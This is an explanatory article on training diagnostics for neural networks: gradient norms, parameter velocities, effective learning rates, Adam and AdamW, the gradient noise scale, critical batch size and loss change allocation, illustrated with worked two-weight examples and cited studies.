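# Gradient norms, parameter velocities and effective learning rates: what they show about how neural networks learn

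## What is measured while a network trains

Engineers and researchers measure gradient norms, parameter velocities and effective learning rates while a neural network trains. A gradient norm measures how strongly the network's error responds to small changes in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A parameter velocity is how far and in what direction the parameters move in one step, and an effective learning rate is the size of that step relative to the size of the parameters. Developers of large language models watch figures like these for weeks, mostly for signs of trouble. Researchers also use them to explain how networks learn, which is harder because many things besides learning can change them.

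### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

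The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small enough step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss. Calculating the gradient over all the training data takes a lot of computation, so training programs use a minibatch instead, a small random sample that changes from step to step. *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) explains that with a sample of one, the computation per step grows with the number of weights but not with the number of training examples. The minibatch gradient matches the full gradient on average, but any single one also contains gradient noise, which comes from the random choice of examples.

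Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the minibatch gradient $g_t$ by a small number $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weights $w_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The number $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent grew out of a 1951 paper by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, which *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls a landmark in numerical optimisation. Despite the method's name, a single step can raise the loss because the gradient estimate is noisy.

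### One step on two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, $w = (3, 4)$, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The minibatch holds one example, with input $x = (-4, 3)$ and target $-2$. The output is 0, the error is 2, and the loss, half the squared error, is also 2. The gradient is the error times the input, which gives $(-8, 6)$.

The gradient norm is the length of this vector, $\sqrt{64+36} = 10$. With $\eta = 0.01$ the update is $(0.08, -0.06)$, the weights move to $(3.08, 3.94)$, and the loss drops to 1.125. The update is the parameter velocity for this step, and its length is 0.1. The weights had length 5, so the relative update is $0.1/5$, or 2 per cent. The last figure is the angular update, the angle between the old weights and the new. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, use it to measure how fast the direction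 of a weight vector changes:

$$\angle(w_t, w_{t+1}) = \arccos\frac{\langle w_t, w_{t+1}\rangle}{\|w_t\|\,\|w_{t+1}\|}$$

The angle here is about 1.15 degrees. For weights whose overall length doesn't affect the output, the effective learning rate under plain SGD is $\eta$ divided by the squared weight norm. The length of these two weights does affect the output, but for weights that met the condition, the same numbers would give $0.01/25 = 0.0004$.

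If the input is instead $(3, 4)$ and the target is 23, the output is 25, the error is again 2, and the gradient is $(6, 8)$. The gradient norm, update length, relative update and new loss are the same as before, but the angle is zero because this step only shortens the weight vector, to $(2.94, 3.92)$. Doubling $\eta$ in either example doubles the update but leaves the gradient norm for that step at 10.

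### Momentum and AdamW

Plain SGD uses only the latest gradient. Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, in which the older ones fade by a factor $\beta$ at every step, and moves the weights along that sum:

$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, z_{t+1}$$

*Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in the online journal Distill, compares gradient descent with momentum to a heavy ball rolling downhill and treats $-z$ as the ball's velocity. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, also calls the running sum $z$ "velocity". Parameter velocity, by contrast, is the change in the weights themselves, here $-\eta z_{t+1}$.

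If the gradient stays constant for many steps, momentum's decaying sum of past gradients settles at $1/(1-\beta)$ times the gradient. A run with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$ then takes steps as long as plain SGD would with $\eta = 1$. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) uses this conversion to predict the gradient norm. If the gradient drops to zero, the weights keep moving for a while, so a small gradient norm does not guarantee that they have stopped.

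Adam goes further and rescales the step separately for each weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep one running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

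The quantities with hats are the two averages, corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba recommend $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. If every gradient grows by a factor $c$, then $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ both grow by $c$ and the step stays the same. Ordinarily no weight moves by much more than $\eta$ in one step, but a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step can move by about $3.2\,\eta$ under the recommended settings.

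The "W" in AdamW stands for weight decay, a shrinking of every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain SGD this has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared weight norm to the loss. Under Adam it does not, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out: the penalty's gradient goes through the same division as everything else, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW applies the shrinkage to the weights directly:

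$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Loshchilov and Hutter reported that AdamW gave a 15 per cent relative improvement in test error on image recognition over Adam with the penalty. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes AdamW as the default optimiser in many modern frameworks. The formula above is PyTorch's version. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes that the decay enters this version only through the product $\eta\lambda$, so a schedule that lowers the learning rate also weakens the decay. The original version multiplies $\lambda$ by the schedule but not by the base learning rate, so the same $\lambda$ can shrink the weights by very different amounts in two codebases.

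If AdamW takes its first step on the two weights using the first example, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, both averages contain a single gradient. $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ therefore reduces to the signs of the gradient's components, $(-1, +1)$, and the new weights are $(3.007, 3.986)$. The relative update is about 0.3 per cent, and it would be the same if the gradient norm were 10,000.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists, among standard training diagnostics, an "update-to-weight ratio" with the formula $\eta\|g\|/\|w\|$. This formula is correct for plain SGD, but for the AdamW step just described it gives 2 per cent, more than six times the true value.

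### What surrounds the optimiser

Normalisation layers, such as LayerNorm, BatchNorm and RMSNorm, rescale the numbers passing between parts of a network so that they keep a standard size. If the weights just before such a layer grow tenfold, the layer cancels the increase, so the length of those weights does not affect the network's output.

Most runs also change the learning rate on a schedule. Warmup raises it from a low value to its peak over the early steps, and decay lowers it afterwards. Kosson and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with and without warmup. The runs without warmup learned faster at first but then fell behind and never caught up. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on a 70-billion-weight language model from the Institute of Foundation Models, gives a peak rate of $1.5\times10^{-4}$ and a minimum of $1.5\times10^{-6}$.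 That decay alone makes the updates a hundred times smaller, regardless of what the network has learned.

Gradient clipping limits the gradient norm to a threshold, often 1. When the norm exceeds the threshold, the training program scales the whole gradient down until the two are equal. With a threshold of 1, $(-8, 6)$ becomes $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Logs normally show the norm before clipping. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this value keeps the information about spikes, and adds that a value above the threshold shows only that clipping acted on that step.

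The largest gradient norm logged in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of 32 training runs of tiny bilingual language models, was 384.6, against a clipping threshold of 1. The study flagged 4,089 of about 11.6 million updates as spikes, meaning that the norm exceeded five times its recent median, and all 32 runs still finished. The paper rightly does not call the runs stable on that basis, since nobody knows what would have happened without clipping.

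A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually together with the optimiser's running averages. When K2-V2's loss rose too high and stayed there, the monitoring software restarted training from the last good checkpoint. Checkpoints also let researchers examine the same network at different stages of training.

### Why these numbers are in every log

According to Defazio, practitioners typically monitor large runs by logging the norms of weights, gradients and activations (the numbers that pass through the network). The K2-V2 team calls loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms its "three key signals".

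The main advantage of the gradient norm is that it takes little extra computation. Training already computes the gradient, and clipping already uses its norm. Calculating the norm takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Computing the gradient takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), by the usual estimate, or nearly 59 million operations per weight for one K2-V2 batch of 9.8 million tokens. Researchers can also measure the norm without a test set and without deciding in advance what the network should be able to do.

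Measurements that are easy to record tend to be reused for other purposes. *OmniOpt* (2026), a benchmark of optimisers, scores the stability of a run by how much its gradient norm varies relative to the norm's average. For some optimisers, most of the variation came from rare single-step bursts, so a bad score did not mean that the run was unsteady throughout.

### Optimiser quantities, internal structure and capability

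Everything computed so far, from the gradient norm to the angle, is an optimiser quantity. It describes how the weights move but not what they compute.

Researchers can also describe a network at the level of its internal structure. Language models contain attention layers, which set how much each word's processing draws on the words before it. In one well-known attention pattern, the network finds the previous place where the current word appeared and copies the word that followed it there. To find such a mechanism, researchers have to examine the internals of a checkpoint on chosen inputs.

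Capability is what the network can do, as measured by a test. After its main training phase, K2-V2 solved none of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. After a further phase with many worked solutions in the data, it solved over 80 per cent of them when allowed 64 attempts at each. Test scores can be unreliable too. The same model's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were unstable during that further phase, which the K2-V2 team attributes partly to changes in the format of its answers that caused the scoring program to misread them.

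A change in an optimiser quantity is sometimes evidence of a change in internal structure or capability. For example, a jump in the gradient norm could accompany the formation of a new attention pattern, but it could also come from the learning-rate schedule, the length of the weights, the batch or the optimiser. The norm alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

The loss and gradient norm can also look normal after a network's updates have become abnormal. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a run in which the researchers deliberately introduced a numerical fault into the attention computation. The spectrum of the updates, which describes how their size is distributed over different directions, became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss started to rise. During that time, the loss and the gradient norm were both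 still falling, as in a healthy run. Because this is one run with a planted fault, it shows only that this can happen.

The opposite case comes from *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which continued training two existing language models on new text. The models had different architectures, one with 8 billion weights and the other with 30 billion, but their gradient norms spiked at the same steps. Both runs used the same data in the same order, so the paper attributes the spikes to particular batches, and it is hard to see what else would explain the shared timing. Someone with only one of the two logs might well have looked for a cause inside the model. Higher learning rates made the spikes taller but did not change the steps at which they occurred.

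I am less convinced by what they make of the parameter norm.

The weight norm shrank by 0.044 per cent in the chosen 30-billion-parameter model and by 0.085 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter one. The paper presents this as a sign that training modified the models only lightly, but a weight vector can turn a long way without changing its length. For example, the first SGD step above moved the weights by 2 per cent of their length and changed that length by only 0.02 per cent.

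## What the gradient norm contains

The gradient norm in a training log is computed on a minibatch, so it combines the slope of the loss over all the data with noise from the choice of examples. In language-model training the noise is often larger than the slope, so the norm can stay nearly constant while the slope changes a lot.

### Signal and noise

Let $G$ be the true gradient, the average over all the data. The gradient from one example is $G$ plus a deviation $n_i$, and the deviations average to zero over the data. For $B$ examples drawn independently, the minibatch gradient is

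$$g = G + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} n_i$$

Its squared length has three parts: the squared length of $G$, twice the dot product of $G$ with the average deviation, and the squared length of the average deviation. Over many possible minibatches the dot product averages to zero. So do the products between the deviations of different examples, because the draws are independent. That leaves $B$ squared deviations divided by $B^2$, and therefore

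$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 = \|G\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. Its trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total per-example variance, meaning the variance of each weight's derivative across examples, summed over all the weights.

Suppose the true gradient has norm 0.1, the total variance is 1,000 and the batch holds 1,000 examples. The expected squared norm is $0.01 + 1 = 1.01$, so the logged norm would be about 1.005. If the true gradient halves, the logged norm drops to 1.001, less than half a per cent lower. If the batch quadruples instead, it drops to 0.51, about half, even though the network is the same.

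If something new starts to form inside the network and the true gradient grows fivefold, the measured gradient norm rises by 11 per cent, which ordinary variation between steps could easily hide. A switch to more varied text that doubled the total variance would raise the norm by 41 per cent.

### Why the norm does not fall to zero

Developers usually train large language models on most texts only once. Suppose that "tea" follows a certain phrase half the time and "coffee" the other half. The best possible model gives each word a probability of 0.5. For the two output scores behind those probabilities, the gradient is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ when the word is "tea" and $(0.5, -0.5)$ when it is "coffee". These average to zero, so the true gradient is zero, but each has length 0.71 and they almost never cancel exactly in a minibatch.

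A network trained for many passes over a small dataset can memorise which word came next in each text, and then the single-example gradients shrink too. According to Defazio, this makes older research a poor guide here. Much of it used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image collections on which the minibatch norm often came close to zero by the end of training. In single-pass training on large datasets, he writes, noise and the overall scale set by the normalisation layers dominate the norm. That scale depends partly on the weight norm, since smaller weights before a normalisation layer have larger gradients.

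A gradient norm that levels off at 1 is therefore not evidence that learning has stopped. In the worked example, the norm would level off at 1 even if the true gradient vanished.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a statistic that compares the two parts, the gradient noise scale. Its simple version is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|G\|^2}$$

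This ratio is measured in examples. In the worked example it is $1{,}000/0.01 = 100{,}000$, and the squared gradient norm of a minibatch that size would be half signal and half noise.

Nobody can compute $G$ exactly on a large dataset, but two batch sizes are enough to estimate both parts. If a small batch of $b$ examples has a gradient with squared norm $q_b$, and a larger batch of $B$ examples has one with squared norm $q_B$, then

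$$\|G\|^2 \approx \frac{B\,q_B - b\,q_b}{B - b}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{b\,B\,(q_b - q_B)}{B - b}$$

With batches of 1,000 and 4,000, the expected squared norms are 1.01 and 0.26. The first formula gives $(1{,}040 - 1{,}010)/3{,}000 = 0.01$ and the second gives $4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75/3{,}000 = 1{,}000$, which are the correct values. When several processors share a batch, measuring both norms takes almost no extra work. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share and the program averages them, so the small-batch norm can be measured before averaging and the large-batch norm after.

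The estimate of $\|G\|^2$ is sensitive to error because it depends on subtracting 1,010 from 1,040. An error of 3 per cent in the larger batch's squared norm can make the estimate negative. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) got some negative values with batches of 1 and 64 in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, so they averaged the numerator and denominator separately over 4,096 batches before dividing. McCandlish and colleagues keep separate running averages of the two for the same reason.

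### Why a large gradient need not mean fast learning

For a step of plain SGD, a second-order approximation gives the expected loss afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w - \eta g)] \approx L(w) - \eta\|G\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. The only term that always lowers the loss contains only the true gradient. Where the loss curves upwards, noise can only raise the expected loss.

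If the curvature in the worked example is 1 in every direction, a step with $\eta = 0.01$ lowers the expected loss by about 0.00005, while a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises it by 0.004. The first is the best step possible with this noise. Without noise, the best step would lower the loss by 0.005, a hundred times as much. The logged gradient norm is about 1 for both noisy steps.

A large true gradient does not guarantee a large drop in the loss either. If the curvature along the gradient is $h$, a noise-free step can reduce the loss by at most $\|G\|^2/(2h)$. A gradient of norm 10 in a direction of curvature 10,000 allows a reduction of at most 0.005, the same as a gradient of norm 0.1 where the curvature is 1. Weights that oscillate across a steep valley can keep producing large gradients while making little progress.

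### Critical batch size

Choosing the best $\eta$ in the same formula gives the largest expected improvement for each batch size:

$$\Delta L_{\text{best}}(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

If the curvature is the same in every direction, $\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}$ equals the simple noise scale. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step while the batch is much smaller than $\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}$, but mostly wastes computation once it is much larger.

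This is a prediction about one step, and McCandlish and colleagues tested it on whole training runs. They trained each network at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and recorded how many steps $S$ and examples $E$ it took to reach a given performance. The results mostly fitted

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

They defined the critical batch size as $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at that size needs twice the minimum of each. The table gives some of their averages over a run.

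| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 900 | 2,000 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting text (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Compressing and rebuilding images of house numbers | 40 | 2 |
| Playing a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 (frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

This is impressive as a rough guide across such different tasks, but it is not precise. The noise scale was twenty times too low on the house numbers.

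Both quantities usually grew during training. For the text model, the noise scale was about 1,000 tokens at the start, compared with an average of 150,000. The learning rate also affects the noise scale, so its growth alone doesn't show how much the network has learned. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose sixteenfold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A smaller learning rate lets the weights settle lower in the valleys of the loss, where the true gradient is smaller.

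In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in newer networks. They released measurements from 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators with 11 million to 1 billion weights. In one language model, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale nearly tenfold. Runs with well-tuned learning rates followed similar curves even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. The noise scale tended to overestimate the critical batch size for classifiers and underestimate it for language models and image generators.

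Merrill and colleagues found a much larger underestimate when they directly measured the critical batch size of OLMo, a family of open language models. From a saved checkpoint they started several short runs with different batch sizes, multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when they multiplied the batch size by $k$. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose loss after 2 billion tokens was within 0.01 of the losses at smaller ones. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, it started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

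Merrill and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, whereas language models train with Adam and there is no reason to expect their curvature to be equal. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives direct evidence that direction matters. In its experiment, a 16-fold increase in batch size partway through language-model training left the loss higher than it would have been without the increase. Keeping the small-batch updates in just the sharpest 0.001 per cent of directions removed up to 59.5 per cent of that gap over the next 8 per cent of training. Keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped. The gradient norm and the simple noise scale count all directions equally, so neither could have revealed this difference between sharp and random directions.

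Estimates that do not use the noise scale agree better. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes with a law that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, $B^* = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. For 20 billion tokens, the length of the language-model runs in *OpenGNS*, the law gives a batch size of 1.6 million tokens, and Aach and colleagues measured up to about 1 million. For 500 billion, it gives about 7 million, while Merrill and colleagues measured 17 million at that point in training. The definitions differ, so agreement within a factor of about two is good. The law does not depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) similarly finds, from another fitted law, that the number of steps needed to reach a target loss at each batch size depends mostly on the token budget and hardly on the number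 of weights.

Because the critical batch size grows during training, developers increasingly enlarge the batch as training proceeds. Merrill and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 documents and later to 4,096. This took 43 per cent fewer steps than keeping the batch at 1,024 and gave a slightly lower loss after a final phase of training, 2.5433 against 2.5486. A run that used 4,096 throughout took 75 per cent fewer steps and ended at 2.5506. That is 0.002 worse than the small-batch run, well within the tolerance of 0.01 in their method, so there is little evidence that a large batch does harm early in training.

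*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the batch grew from about 1 million to 25 million tokens. If the per-example variance stayed constant, the noise in the gradient norm would drop to about a fifth of its initial value, which anyone reading the log without the batch schedule could mistake for convergence. The paper adds that the critical batch size does not determine the learning rate for a larger batch. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size left visible bends in the loss curve, and an exponent of 0.53, found by trial, worked better than 0.5.

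### Layers and clipping

Most logs contain a single global norm, the square root of the sum of the squared layer norms, so the layers with the largest gradients dominate it. Suppose one layer has a gradient norm of 1 and eleven others have 0.1 each. The global norm is 1.05. If the gradient norm of one small layer triples, the global norm rises by about 3.5 per cent, the same as if the large layer's norm had risen by 4 per cent. A mechanism that forms in one or two layers could therefore show clearly in the per-layer norms but barely change the global one.

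Optimiser settings can also change per-layer gradient norms. Defazio trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, at a constant learning rate and divided each normalised layer's gradient norm by its weight norm. The ratios started out different and quickly converged to the same value, which he had predicted from the learning rate and weight decay alone. These settings are enough to explain the convergence, although it looks like coordinated learning on a plot. Once the ratios have converged, a layer with a larger weight norm also has a larger gradient norm, so the raw norms do not rank layers by how much they are learning.

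Clipping can remove almost all variation from the global norm. In the worked example with a true norm of 0.1, the norm before clipping stays around 1.005. With a threshold of 1, noise alone would trigger clipping on many steps, and the norm after clipping would be nearly constant. Quadrupling the batch size would mostly stop the clipping.

Per-layer norms logged after clipping can mislead, because clipping by the global norm scales every layer by the same factor. If the norm of the large layer among the twelve jumps from 1 to 10, the global norm becomes 10 and the program divides every gradient by 10. The norms of the other eleven layers then drop from about 0.095 to 0.01 in the clipped log, even though their unclipped gradients did not change. Clipping also makes estimates of the noise scale unreliable, because the two-batch formulas hold only for unclipped gradients.

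### Models of different sizes

Splitting one weight into two changes the gradient norm. If a network multiplies its input by a weight $w$, replacing $w$ with the sum of two weights, $a + b$, leaves the output and the loss the same. But $a$ and $b$ each have the derivative that $w$ had, so the gradient norm is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. Adding layers also adds terms to the sum of squares in the norm. If every layer in both networks had the same gradient norm, a network with 48 layers would have twice the global norm of one with 12.

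Real networks also differ in their starting weights and internal scaling, so no fixed correction for size works for all of them. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient noise in untrained OLMo 2 models, using batches of four sequences. From a fitted curve, they estimated its typical length as 5.41 for a model with 100 million weights, 8.64 for 600 million and 9.77 for 1 billion, so the largest model's noise was 1.8 times the smallest one's.

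Fazla and colleagues then moved the weights away from their starting values in random directions, again without training. The noise variance grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved for the smallest model, and to that distance raised to the power 1.49 for the largest. Random movement is very unlikely to build a useful mechanism, so the gradient norm can grow without one. The test is somewhat artificial because training does not move weights at random, although they did move the output layer further than the rest to imitate what they had seen in real runs.

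Changing a fixed multiplier can affect the gradient norm even more than changing size. Tao and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and sometimes through a shared expert that processes every token. They compared several rules for adding the experts' outputs. With four selected experts per token, the typical gradient in those experts' output weights was a quarter as large under one common rule as under their own rule, while the shared expert's gradient was the same under both. The networks were randomly initialised and the error signal coming back from the later layers was identical, so the multipliers alone caused the difference.

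Width can also change the balance between signal and noise. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* examined the gradient with respect to a layer's activations in LLaMA-style models, Pythia and a small image classifier. In wider networks, average gradients from two separate samples of data pointed in opposing directions less often. The result does not carry over directly to the norm in a training log, which is computed from weight gradients. But it suggests that dividing that norm by the square root of the number of weights would not make two models of different widths comparable.

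The noise scale is better for comparing models of different sizes, because the number of weights largely cancels when one part of the squared norm is divided by the other. McCandlish and colleagues compared text models of three sizes and found roughly the same noise scale whenever the models had the same loss. The larger models ended with higher noise scales because they reached lower losses. Aach and colleagues found the same for networks of different widths, including language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. They had scaled the starting weights and learning rates with muP, a set of rules designed to keep training behaviour similar as width grows.

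## Parameter velocity: how far and in what direction the weights move

How far the weights move depends on the gradient, the learning rate, momentum and the optimiser's rescaling, so researchers measure the movement separately from the gradient. They can measure it for the whole network, one layer or a single weight.

### Step, path and displacement

Let $u_t = w_{t+1} - w_t$ be the update at step $t$. Its length $\|u_t\|$ is the update norm. Over $T$ steps, the path length $P$ adds up the lengths of all the updates, while the displacement $D$ is the straight-line distance from the start:

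$$P = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|u_t\|, \qquad D = \|w_T - w_0\|$$

The cosine between successive updates compares their directions:

$$\cos(u_t, u_{t+1}) = \frac{\langle u_t, u_{t+1}\rangle}{\|u_t\|\,\|u_{t+1}\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a run takes 10,000 steps of length 0.01. The path is 100 long whatever the directions. If all the updates agree, the displacement is also 100. To find the displacement for random directions, expand its square:

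$$D^2 = \sum_t \|u_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\langle u_s, u_t\rangle$$

The dot products average to zero, which leaves $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$, so the weights end up about 1 from where they started.

Real training runs fall somewhere between a straight line and a random walk, and the cosine between successive updates is a poor guide to where. Suppose every update is random except for a tenth of its length, which always points in one fixed direction. The cosine between two updates is then only about 0.01, but the fixed parts add up, and after 10,000 steps the displacement is about 10 times that of a random walk with steps of the same size. Momentum can produce a high cosine with less displacement. With $\beta = 0.9$ and gradients that are pure noise, successive updates have a cosine of about 0.9 because they share most of their running sum, but after 10,000 steps the displacement is only about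 4.4 times that of the random walk.

Measured path length also depends on the checkpoint interval. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the random run appears as ten moves of length 0.32, which gives a path length of about 3.2 instead of 100. Path lengths from two studies are comparable only if their checkpoints are the same number of steps apart.

Other measures compare positions along the path. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) averages the cosine between the weight vectors at every pair of saved points. A high average can mean only that the weight vector was long at the start and moved little. If it starts with length 10 and moves a distance of 1 at right angles to its starting direction, the cosine between start and end is 0.995.

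*No Wrong Turns* (2023) compares each minibatch gradient with the direction between the current weights and the final ones. The cosine was almost always positive, so nearly every gradient step moved the weights at least slightly towards where training ended. The paper takes this as a sign that learning is remarkably consistent, but a random walk would give the same result, because its final position is the sum of all its steps and each step therefore points slightly towards it. In the random run above, the first step would have a cosine of about 0.01 with the direction to the end, and in a network with millions of weights, random variation would very rarely make that cosine negative.

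These quantities, calculated for each layer, show where in the network the weights moved, but the optimiser's settings affect them in every layer. For instance, in long runs with weight decay, the relative update tends to settle at a level that depends on those settings.

### Gradient norm and velocity under Adam

Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the gradient norm 100 times larger, and under plain SGD the next update is 100 times longer too. Under Adam the factor cancels almost exactly, so the path barely changes. The cancellation is inexact because of the small constant $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ takes steps of half the usual size before the loss is scaled and 99 per cent of the usual size afterwards. Gradient clipping can also alter the path, since a threshold that rarely mattered before may now apply at every step.

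This can happen by accident when a programmer sums the loss over the tokens in a batch instead of averaging it, which multiplies every gradient by the number of tokens. The logged gradient norm then looks alarmingly large, but the weights move much as before.

A sudden change in the gradient does not cancel out of Adam's update, because Adam's two averages adjust at different speeds. If a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, both averages equal 1 and each update has length $\eta$. Suppose the gradient then jumps to 100 for a single step. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the average gradient becomes $0.9 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9$. If $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the average square becomes $0.95 + 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 500.95$ and its root is 22.4, so the update is 0.49 times its usual size. If $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the average square is only about 11 and its root is 3.3, so the update is 3.3 times its usual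 size.

| Steps after the jump | Gradient | Update, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | Update, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0.49 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The same jump in the gradient shortens the update under one common setting and lengthens it under another. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the weight is still moving at less than half its usual speed 1,000 steps after the jump, even though its gradient returned to 1 immediately afterward. Someone who saw only the velocity might think the weight had nearly finished learning.

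*The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) proves that $v_t \geq m_t^2$ holds for every sequence of gradients only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. In that case Adam never moves a weight by more than $\eta$ in one step, apart from weight decay. For other settings, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest possible ratio once the averages have had time to settle:

$$\frac{|m_t|}{\sqrt{v_t}} \leq \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}$$

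With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Adam's update to a weight can be at most 1.17 times the learning rate for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 7.3 times for $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Reaching 7.3 would take a gradient that keeps its sign and grows by 11 per cent at every step.

Slower gradient growth has a smaller effect through the same mechanism. *Why $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) isolates a term in Adam's update equal to the gradient's relative growth rate times the difference between the memory times of the two averages. These times are roughly 10 steps for $\beta = 0.9$, 20 for 0.95 and 1,000 for 0.999. If a gradient grows by 0.01 per cent per step, the update is about 9 per cent larger than usual with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 0.1 per cent larger with 0.95.

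### Which movements lower the loss

A long update does not have to reduce the loss. To find out which movements did, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, multiplied each weight's movement by the derivative of the loss over the whole training set. They called the result Loss Change Allocation:

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}(w_t)\,\bigl(w_{t+1,i} - w_{t,i}\bigr)$$

A negative value means that the weight's movement helped lower the loss at that step, and a positive value means that it helped raise it. If the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is zero throughout a step, the value is zero however far the weight moves.

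In the first two-weight example, the gradient was $(-8, 6)$ and the update was $(0.08, -0.06)$. Multiplying them weight by weight gives allocations of −0.64 and −0.36, which add up to −1. The loss fell by only 0.875 because the gradient shrank during the step. Using the average of the gradients at the start and end of the step gives allocations of −0.56 and −0.315, which add up to the actual change of −0.875.

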